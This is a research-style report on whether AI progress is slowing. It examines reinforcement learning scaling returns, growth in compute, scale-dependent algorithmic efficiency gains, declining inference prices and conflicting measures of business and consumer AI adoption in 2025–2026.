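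If the slope has doubled, reinforcement learning would be as effective as inference, and matching a GPT generation would take a thousandfold expansion of reinforcement learning compute instead of a millionfold one. For a developer that already divides its training compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, that expansion would multiply the total by about 500, which would take nearly four years at fivefold growth a year. Ord's main point therefore holds even on a generous version of the reply. The period when reinforcement learning could expand while adding little to total training compute is over, or soon will be.

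Epoch AI's other reply is that the inference cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at about a third of the total cost. This helps customers who can wait a year, but it does little for a developer trying to build the next frontier model, which will be expensive to run when it comes out.

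The forecast of a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 rested on the same reasoning as Ord's. There is no sign of a slowdown yet, and the ECI was still on its faster trend in November 2026. However, the forecast was originally about the time horizon, which METR can no longer measure precisely for the newest models. The forecast also has another year to come true.

The steady pace does not show that Ord was wrong about reinforcement learning. Developers may have spent 2026 using up the "jump or two" that Ord expected. They may also have made reinforcement learning more efficient, gone back to larger pretraining runs, or found better methods with the help of AI. Any of these could have kept the ECI on trend, but they have very different implications for 2027. If developers were using up the last cheap increases, the slowdown is still to come.

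### How fast compute is growing

Developers have to keep multiplying their compute to keep progress steady, even if the return on it never falls. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. *Data Insights* also reports about sixfold growth in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

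Growth in chip capacity has therefore slowed, though from an exceptional year. Some evidence suggests growth has dropped further since 2024, but the change is too small to be statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between two generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, another kind of AI chip, doubled between the second and third quarters.

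Raw computing power also understates how much inference the new equipment can do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The leading developers are growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

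Spending is an imperfect guide to how much compute goes into improving models, because it includes the cost of serving customers. A company whose sales grow quickly may need a much larger budget without training anything bigger. The amount of compute a dollar buys also changes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in chip performance per dollar at about 30% a year. At that rate, four times the money buys about 5.2 times the compute a year later. But the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so developers who rented at the new prices got less compute for their money.

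### Does the AI100 report show that scaling is reaching its limits?

A panel of 12 experts, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, reported in November 2026 that ever more compute and data powered the main advances in generative AI of the past five years, but that this approach "is running into data and compute constraints". The panel also concluded that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and the use of more compute during inference. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the main conclusions of the panel's report, the third from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100).

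Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel thinks scaling is nearing its limits because developers are running out of fresh, good-quality text and the compute that a frontier model needs "costs too much". The panel expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and "more time to reason".

A shortage of data would lower scaling returns. The scaling law assumes that the amount of training text grows with compute. A developer that has already used the good text must repeat it or add worse text, so the loss falls by less than the law predicts. This is a good argument about pretraining, but it applies less to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts and the developer needs new problems and reliable ways to check the answers. It applies even less to inference.

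The cost of compute affects how fast developers can scale up, but not how much improvement they get from a given increase in compute. The claim that compute "costs too much" in 2026 is hard to reconcile with a company that quadruples its spending every year. The panel has a stronger case about the end of the decade, given Epoch AI's estimates from May.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They could increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share, but that cannot continue indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of chip sales in the autumn figures,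 it reaches that level in about three years.

After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the chip supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Even so, it does not expect progress to hit a "wall". If budgets stayed flat, companies would still add chips each year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could train better models on the same amount of compute.

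The AI100 panel's last conclusion is that the past five years were unprecedented and that, if the pace continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel did not forecast a slowdown in capability either, although Constantin's headline could give that impression. It has a reasonable case that pretraining on ever more text is giving way to other methods. That does not show that extra compute as a whole has stopped improving models, because "more time to reason" also uses more compute.

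### How steady progress could hide falling returns

In the simple formula for the yearly gain in capability, faster growth in compute or efficiency can make up for a lower scaling return. The ECI shows only the resulting gain, about 14 points a year, which very different combinations of growth rates and scaling return can produce. The growth rates below are assumptions, chosen to be roughly realistic.

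| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 13.0 | 14 |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 11.2 | 14 |
| 4-fold | 9-fold | 9.0 | 14 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.0 | 11.4 |

If developers had raised the growth of their compute from fourfold to sixfold a year, the return on compute could have dropped by 14% without affecting the ECI. If methods had instead improved twice as fast, the low end of Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, efficiency would have grown ninefold a year rather than threefold, and the return on compute could have fallen by almost a third while the trend line stayed straight.

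The last row shows the opposite case, in which the return is the same as in the first row but compute grows only as fast as the chip supply. The yearly gain drops by about a fifth. Anyone who looked only at capability might conclude that scaling had stopped working, when in fact developers couldn't buy enough chips. With the usual scatter in the ECI, even a drop of that size would take more than a year to notice.

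Developers can tell these cases apart by training a series of small models with one method, drawing the curve and checking whether the large model lands on it. Investors see what the compute costs, and users see how good the product is, but neither knows how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better methods. Investors might get a hint if progress came to depend mainly on longer reasoning, because a developer's cost of serving each customer would rise. Its accounts could show this while its models were still improving. But that cost also rises when customers give the models longer and harder jobs, which would be a sign of growing demand.

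## Are efficiency gains slowing?

Developers also become more efficient by finding better methods, and no public evidence shows that these gains are slowing. But the evidence is so limited that efficiency growth could halve and no one outside the leading developers could tell. Some of the gains that researchers used to credit to better methods are a side effect of using more compute.

### A gain that changes with scale

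Researchers express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat this gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. If the old method needs an amount of compute *C* to reach some level of performance, the new method needs only

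C / f(C)

where *f(C)* is the gain at that scale. Suppose a new method needs 25 units of compute where the old one needed 100, and 1,000 units where the old one needed 10,000. The gain is 4 at the smaller scale and 10 at the larger. A university group that tested the method on small models would call it a fourfold improvement, while a company training large models would get more than twice that.

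Earlier work mostly assumed that a single number could describe efficiency gains. In the best-known example, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods for pretraining language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given performance halving roughly every eight months. They inferred this from the results of published models, so they couldn't tell from the figure which inventions had produced the gain.

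### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to rebuild that total from its parts. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then swapped out one modern component at a time, an experiment known as an ablation. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A better way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and moving a normalisation step cut it by a factor of 1.87. A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, cut it by a factor of only 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

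These gains do not simply multiply. Combining the separate results, including the gain from replacing an older type of network called the LSTM with the Transformer, suggests that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When the team compared the two directly, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. The team attributes the gap to the parts of a system being suited to each other. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing both engines in a modern car would overstate the modern engine's advantage.

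The experiments couldn't cover everything. Adding rough estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brings the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. When the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the Transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew, with a scaling exponent of 0.093 compared with 0.067 for LSTMs. The Transformers' efficiency advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold over the range tested. Extrapolating to the compute of notable 2023 models gives a 352-fold gain for the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers.

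A better division of compute between model size and training text contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. The standard advice from 2020 was to put most extra compute into a larger model, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. All other changes together contributed a 2.6-fold gain.

The reconstructed total gain is 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. Gains of this kind multiply, so counting doublings makes their shares easier to compare. The two changes that depend on scale account for about 10.4 of the doublings, or 88%.

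The total is not very reliable. It is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate the team set out to explain, and an earlier draft put it at 6,930. The team estimates the 2023 gain at about 100,000 times the compute used by the largest LSTMs in its experiments, which was less than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to a quarter could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs have also had far less tuning than Transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable, because it held in every variation the team tried.

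### Slower growth in compute would look like slower efficiency growth

If an invention's efficiency gain grows with scale, measured efficiency can keep rising for years without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

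That 63% is based on compute growing about 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. If the advantage over LSTMs continues to follow the same power of compute, slower compute growth would reduce the 63% as follows.

| Yearly growth in compute | Apparent efficiency growth against LSTMs | Against ordinary Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 63% | 0% |
| 2.5-fold | 37% | 0% |
| 1.5-fold | 15% | 0% |
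| None | 0% | 0% |

If growth in developers' compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, measured efficiency growth could fall by more than a third even if researchers had as many good ideas as ever. Someone who saw both growth rates drop might conclude that AI had hit two limits rather than one.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth in hardware performance per dollar, investment and algorithmic efficiency to estimate that "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year. If efficiency depends on scale, these factors are not independent, and a cut in investment would reduce growth by more than the calculation implies. Less compute would also make new methods harder to find. Some methods may look useless in small experiments and help only in large ones, which a developer short of compute would be reluctant to run.

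*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts that past efficiency gains mostly favoured large scales, but suggests that this may be because compute was growing. Researchers with ever larger budgets had reason to look for methods that suit large training runs. If compute stayed limited, they might look for methods that work better in small ones, as academic groups already do to some extent. Efficiency growth would then dip when compute growth slowed and later partly recover. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against projecting past efficiency gains into the future.

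Nobody has tested this on frontier models, because the leading developers' compute has never stopped growing for long enough.

### Better text

The MIT reconstruction ends in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, cover later years and test training data, though only with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a typical public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on the different combinations of recipe and text and compared them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At the largest scale they tried, six years of improvements in text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while six years of improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

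Together, the two kinds of gain improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If their compute savings didn't overlap, the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold. Patel and Han consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the compute savings clearly overlap, much as they did in the MIT ablations.

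These proportions may not apply to frontier models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can often learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Many improvements to model recipes also made very large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

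Still, the result shows one way efficiency gains could run out. Most of the text collections Patel and Han tested were selections from the same web archive, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. After that, developers would need new sources or text written by models. Patel and Han did not test whether model-written text works well enough. If it doesn't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, although they have no particular reason to think this is happening.

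### What the same score costs

Training efficiency matters to developers, but customers are more likely to notice inference efficiency, which affects the cost of getting an answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) calculates what it cost to run three benchmarks on dozens of models. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone charged, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheaper per token but cost more to use if it writes many more of them.

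To find how fast the price of the same score fell, they fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

The last coefficient, *β₂*, gives the yearly change in price for a given score. The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
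| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The paper summarises this as prices falling by a factor of five to ten each year. The programming result is based on only 13 prices, and its range includes a rise in prices.

Only part of the fall in prices came from better methods. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, the team looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves a gain of about threefold a year from better methods.

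The threefold figure applies only to the best-value models. Across all the open-weight models in the data, the price of a given GPQA score fell 1.2-fold a year, which is less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. *The Price of Progress* suggests that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed or skills that the benchmark doesn't cover. That is plausible, but using only the best-value models means the efficiency estimate is based on just 35 prices for GPQA and 30 for the mathematics test.

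Prices also fell much faster in the highest band of GPQA scores (31-fold a year) than in the lowest (1.7-fold). One possible reason is that prices fall fastest soon after a score first becomes achievable, when developers are still learning how to match it with smaller models. If so, the price of any fixed score will fall more slowly as the score gets older, even if methods are improving as fast as ever. The study can't confirm this because it compares different scores over the same 20 months.

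The cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching the same score fell. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as much of it, setting the record costs ten times as much.

The team also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant cost. On GPQA, the best-value models' odds of a correct answer multiplied by about 3.7 each year, compared with about 2 at constant cost. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise in a year to 79%, or to 66% at constant cost. On the logarithmic scale that the paper uses, progress at constant cost was about half as fast.

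About half of the improvement on GPQA during the period went along with higher spending per answer, which doesn't mean that progress halved. Customers with a fixed budget already experience slower progress than the record scores suggest. That share was much smaller on the other two benchmarks, about a fifth for programming and a sixth for mathematics. Allowing for cost made no difference among the seven models that set GPQA records, though seven is too few to show much.

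### Why a price cut is not an efficiency gain

Token prices don't reliably track efficiency. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 to serve them. If it cuts its price to $7 because a rival appears, customers pay 30% less, but serving the tokens takes just as much compute and the developer's margin falls from $4 to $1. If it instead doubles its efficiency and serves the tokens for $3, it may keep charging $10 if it has too few chips to meet demand.

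Model prices can change for reasons other than efficiency. *The Price of Progress* found a sudden price drop among closed models with middling GPQA scores but not among open-weight models, and the team suspects that competition caused it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage of compute would push up the price of frontier models even while training and inference became more efficient.

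Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more compute to train it. They can train a small model for far longer than its size would normally justify, or train it on a larger model's answers (distillation). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Customers see a lower price, but the developer may have saved no compute overall. For this reason, and because hardware and profit margins also change, Tadepalli rejects the raw fall in the price of a fixed level of ability, 9-fold to 900-fold a year, as a measure of efficiency. The lower prices that firms paid in 2026 are an unreliable measure of efficiency for the same reasons.

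Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This large efficiency gain may come from chips better suited to inference rather than from better models. If so, *The Price of Progress* removes too little of the hardware's contribution when it divides by the price of raw compute, and the threefold estimate for better methods includes some gains from better chips. This is only a suspicion, because the two studies cover different periods.

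### Could anyone see the rate change?

Tadepalli needed a single figure for efficiency growth but found four estimates that differ by an order of magnitude. The estimates are in log points, which can be added across years, unlike multiples, which compound.

| What the estimate covers | Period | Log points a year | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for a fixed GPQA score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.17 | 3.2-fold |
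| Pretraining of language models | 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | 2.7-fold |
| Training of image-recognition models | About a decade from 2012 | 0.92 | 2.5-fold |
| Language-model methods that don't depend on scale | 2012 to 2023 | 0.09 | 1.1-fold |

The lowest estimate, the small remainder from the MIT experiments, differs in kind from the others because it describes roughly how fast efficiency would have grown if compute had stayed at a fixed, small scale. The other three are similar, but they concern inference, language training and image recognition, which need not improve at the same rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, which also appear to agree. The first is the 2024 estimate for pretraining, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is the inference estimate from *The Price of Progress*.

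Tadepalli's weighted average for efficiency growth is 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, with a plausible range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli estimated this to find out whether AI could speed up its own development indefinitely without more compute or human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, that requires efficiency to grow faster than research effort, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The average is barely above this threshold, so a slowdown far too small to detect in any existing data could determine whether the requirement is met.

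Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found an even wider spread in published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold when error ranges are included. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. That guess is higher than most of Tadepalli's figures partly because it includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, for which developers have published very little data.

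Researchers usually estimate the rate of efficiency gains by looking for models that reach the same ability with less and less compute. These estimates can be badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, probably because OpenAI and xAI had different methods all along. Treating that difference as a normal month of progress would imply that efficiency improves about 244-million-fold in a year.

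Efficiency can differ greatly between companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that developers' own technology could change the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61. Improvements shared by all developers came to only 7.5-fold over the period studied, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. A chart could therefore show a burst of progress just because an unusually efficient company had released a model.

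No existing data series can reliably show whether the rate of efficiency gains has changed. The 2024 estimate covers more than a decade, but its method assumes that efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate, so it could not show a slowdown. It also stops before the first reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on a 2024 study for its figure of two- to sixfold a year. The record for inference is much shorter, and Epoch AI's comparison of agent capacity with compute covers only one year.

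Patel and Han's experiment comes closest, because it applies the same procedure to every year from 2019 to 2025. But each year's result depends on one recipe and one collection of text, so an odd choice can look like a change in the trend. For example, a collection called the Pile did much worse than the older one from 2019, probably because its scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code were little help with the test questions.

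Judging by the error ranges in *The Price of Progress*, another 20 months of data would probably not be enough to detect a slowdown. Suppose researchers repeated the paper's GPQA analysis of open-weight models over those 20 months with the same precision. If the yearly gain from better methods had dropped from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold, which is half as many doublings, a standard statistical test would have about a 15% chance of detecting the drop. If the gains had stopped completely, the chance would be only about 45%.

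The only recent sign of a change suggests that efficiency gains are speeding up. If Cotra is right about how much the development of better methods has sped up at Anthropic, efficiency gains there have accelerated sharply, but that estimate isn't based on measurements of the compute those methods save.

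## Has the spread of AI to people and firms levelled off?

Counts of the people and firms using AI were still rising in late 2026. The share of American firms using AI grew faster over the summer than it had in the winter, and OpenAI reported that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months. But estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, and counts of users are a poor guide to whether AI progress is slowing.

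These figures measure only adoption, so a firm that asks a chatbot one question a fortnight counts as much as one that runs AI agents all day.

### Four ways to count

The US Census Bureau asks firms about their use of AI through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks it sends the survey to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, and about 20,000 reply (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, looks at what its roughly 85,000 American customers buy. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 5,000 to 6,000 people report each quarter whether they use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for their jobs. AI developers also publish counts of their users.

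| Count | Who is in it | When it appears | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that say they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | About 18 days after the two weeks end | 25.0% of firms, to 1 November 2026 |
| Ramp | Firms that paid for an AI product that month | About 11 days after the month ends | 56.8% of Ramp's customers, October 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who say they use generative AI for their job | November's result was still the latest in April | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
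| OpenAI | People who used ChatGPT in the past week | When the company chooses | Over 1.2 billion, December 2026 |

The Census reading comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the official data compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Ramp reading comes from Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

Household surveys count people whose employers don't know they use AI, but their results are slow to appear. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reported in August on a question the Census Bureau had asked workers in March. The surveys also show that some of this use is infrequent. In Allen's figures, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week.

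OpenAI's count covers the most people and is the hardest to check. The company reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported more than 1 billion active users at the end of July. On 2 November an OpenAI manager gave a figure of 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Paying users have grown faster. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives more than 50 million personal subscribers and 9 million business users in February, and more than 100 million paying users in December. Even if the December figure includes business users, that is a rise of about 70%, compared with a third for weekly users.

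OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but the Wall Street Journal reported this only in late April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some count each firm equally and others weight firms by employment. If 40% of American firms with at least 250 employees and 20% of smaller firms used AI, about 20% of all firms would use it, because the large ones make up only 0.9% of firms. But the large ones employ 56% of workers, so about 31% of workers would be at a firm that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found a similar gap in Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26, when 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

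Surveys of executives produce the highest figures, partly for the same reason. The Atlanta Fed's survey of about 1,000 business leaders found that 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI, but it also counted robotics and autonomous vehicles. For language models alone, the figure was 54%. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the other surveys with one by McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, and over a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Firms whose executives report using AI may not use it much, either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

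The wording of the question also greatly affects the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". About a tenth of firms said yes that September, when Ramp's figure was 44%. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's interviews with respondents, some of whom used AI for hiring or accounting but had answered no because they didn't think of that as production. When the Bureau asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the figure rose to 17.3%. The new question is better, but its results can't be compared with earlier ones to show a trend, and one Census economist had opposed the change for that reason.

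In October 2026, after an executive order from President Trump, the survey was reworded again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share of firms using AI dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of firms now answered "do not know", compared with 10 or 11% in late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name confused firms, but differences of less than a percentage point between readings from before and after the change are no longer reliable.

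The better question closed less than a quarter of the gap with Ramp. Most of the rest probably comes from who Ramp's customers are. Ramp concedes that firms which choose its software may be keener on AI than others, and a comparison of similar firms suggests that this keenness explains more of the gap than their size or industry does.

| Group | Census Bureau | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest firms | 23% | 50% |
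| Largest firms | 41% | 66% |
| Information (including software) | 40% | 80% |
| Finance and insurance | 34% | 74% |
| Retail | 14% | 50% |

The Census figures by industry, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), are from May 2026, and the others are from the early autumn. The two sources also use different cutoffs between small and large firms. Even so, Ramp's smallest customers are more likely to pay for AI than America's largest firms are to say they use it. That would be very odd if Ramp's customers were typical, because the Census question is broader and includes free tools. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, therefore goes too far when it concludes from Ramp's data that "more than half of all businesses" pay for AI.

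Ramp's data also has gaps, because it misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI features inside other software. OpenAI complained to Axios that its big corporate deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card" (*Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*). Ramp tracks invoices and bank transfers too, but only those that go through Ramp. A payment also doesn't prove that anyone used the product.

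When judging whether adoption has levelled off, a change in how it is measured matters more than an error in the level. In April 2026, Ramp put OpenAI's share of businesses at 32.3%. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the first release after a change of method that summer, put the share at 39.5% and described it as essentially flat. The apparent growth of about seven points therefore came from better tracking.

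Some measures of AI adoption cannot fall. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, even if it has since cancelled every subscription. The bank separately counts firms that are paying now, and only that count could show a decline.

### The false alarm of 2025

In June 2025, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that Ramp's index seemed to be flattening after ten months of increases. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* reported that the index slipped in June and recovered in July, as the Census figure fell from 9.3% to 8.4%. In September the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data showing that AI use at large companies was falling, and Ramp's index then stalled.

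| Month | Share of Ramp's customers paying for AI |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 44.5% |
| September 2025 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | 44.8% |
| November 2025 | 45% |
| December 2025 | 46.6% |
| July 2026 | 56% |
| August 2026 | 55.2% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% |

Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that adoption was flat, but when it came to whether the bubble was popping, Kharazian wrote, "I'm not calling it yet." Kharazian thought that much better models had driven the rapid growth earlier in 2025 and that their effect had now faded. Kharazian expected adoption to speed up again if models made another leap, or if firms learned from early adopters what AI was good for.

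Nobody could check this against the official figures. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* noted that a 44-day government shutdown had left the Census Bureau with nothing new to publish since September. When the survey resumed, its question had changed.

The alarm ended within a month. In December, Ramp's index had its biggest rise since April. It passed 50% in the spring and reached 56% in July, about five points higher than in the previous quarterly report, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Ramp's new method may explain some of that increase, but AI use also rose in the Census survey throughout the period from November 2025 until October 2026, when the survey's wording stayed the same.

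Adoption paused while the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising as fast as before, so the pause was a false sign that the technology was slowing.

### Why growth slows as a market fills

New adopters can only come from among those who haven't adopted yet. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve:

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, the largest share that will ever adopt, *r* is the speed of adoption, and *t₀* is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Growth is slow at first because few people have seen the technology work, fastest at *t₀*, and slow again as few potential adopters remain.

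In an invented example, adoption has a ceiling of 100% of firms, and the odds that a firm has adopted (adopters divided by non-adopters) double every year. In a second case, the technology suddenly starts improving faster after year 4, and from then on the odds triple every year.

| Year | Share, odds doubling | Gain in points | Share, odds tripling after year 4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
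| 0 | 10% | | 10% | |
| 1 | 18% | 8 | 18% | 8 |
| 2 | 31% | 13 | 31% | 13 |
| 3 | 47% | 16 | 47% | 16 |
| 4 | 64% | 17 | 64% | 17 |
| 5 | 78% | 14 | 84% | 20 |
| 6 | 88% | 10 | 94% | 10 |

The better technology raises adoption by a few percentage points in year 5, but that gain halves a year later. By then 94% of firms have adopted, so no improvement could add more than another six points.

Ramp's index is around the middle of such a curve if its ceiling is 100%. The odds that a Ramp customer pays for AI rose by a factor of 1.62 in the year to October 2026. At that rate, the index would gain about 11 points by October 2027, almost as many as in the past year, so the ceiling should hardly be slowing its growth yet. The index would take about four years to reach 90%, which is hard to reconcile with Ramp's statement in the summer that the share of firms using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%".

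But nobody knows what share of Ramp's customers will ever pay for AI. If it is only 65%, the same two readings imply a gain of about 5 points over the next year. A fall in the annual gain from 12 points to 5 could therefore mean either that AI had stopped attracting firms or that nearly every firm with a use for it already had it.

AI adoption is more widespread in some industries than in others. In Ramp's data, 74% of technology firms and 36% of retailers paid for AI in October 2025. By September 2026, the share had reached 80% in the information sector and 50% in retail. That month, the information sector's share fell by 0.1 percentage points, while construction and retail each gained more than 1.5 points. An investor who watched only software companies, the earliest adopters, might think the whole market had stalled.

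The Census figures are much lower on the S-curve, where gains should still be getting bigger, and the gains are indeed growing. The share of firms using AI, averaged over four surveys at a time to reduce noise, rose from 17.5% in late 2025 to 19.9% in the spring and 23.9% in September, at 20-week intervals. The odds of a firm using AI rose by 17% over the first 20 weeks and by 26% over the next 20, so adoption sped up more than an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% would produce alone.

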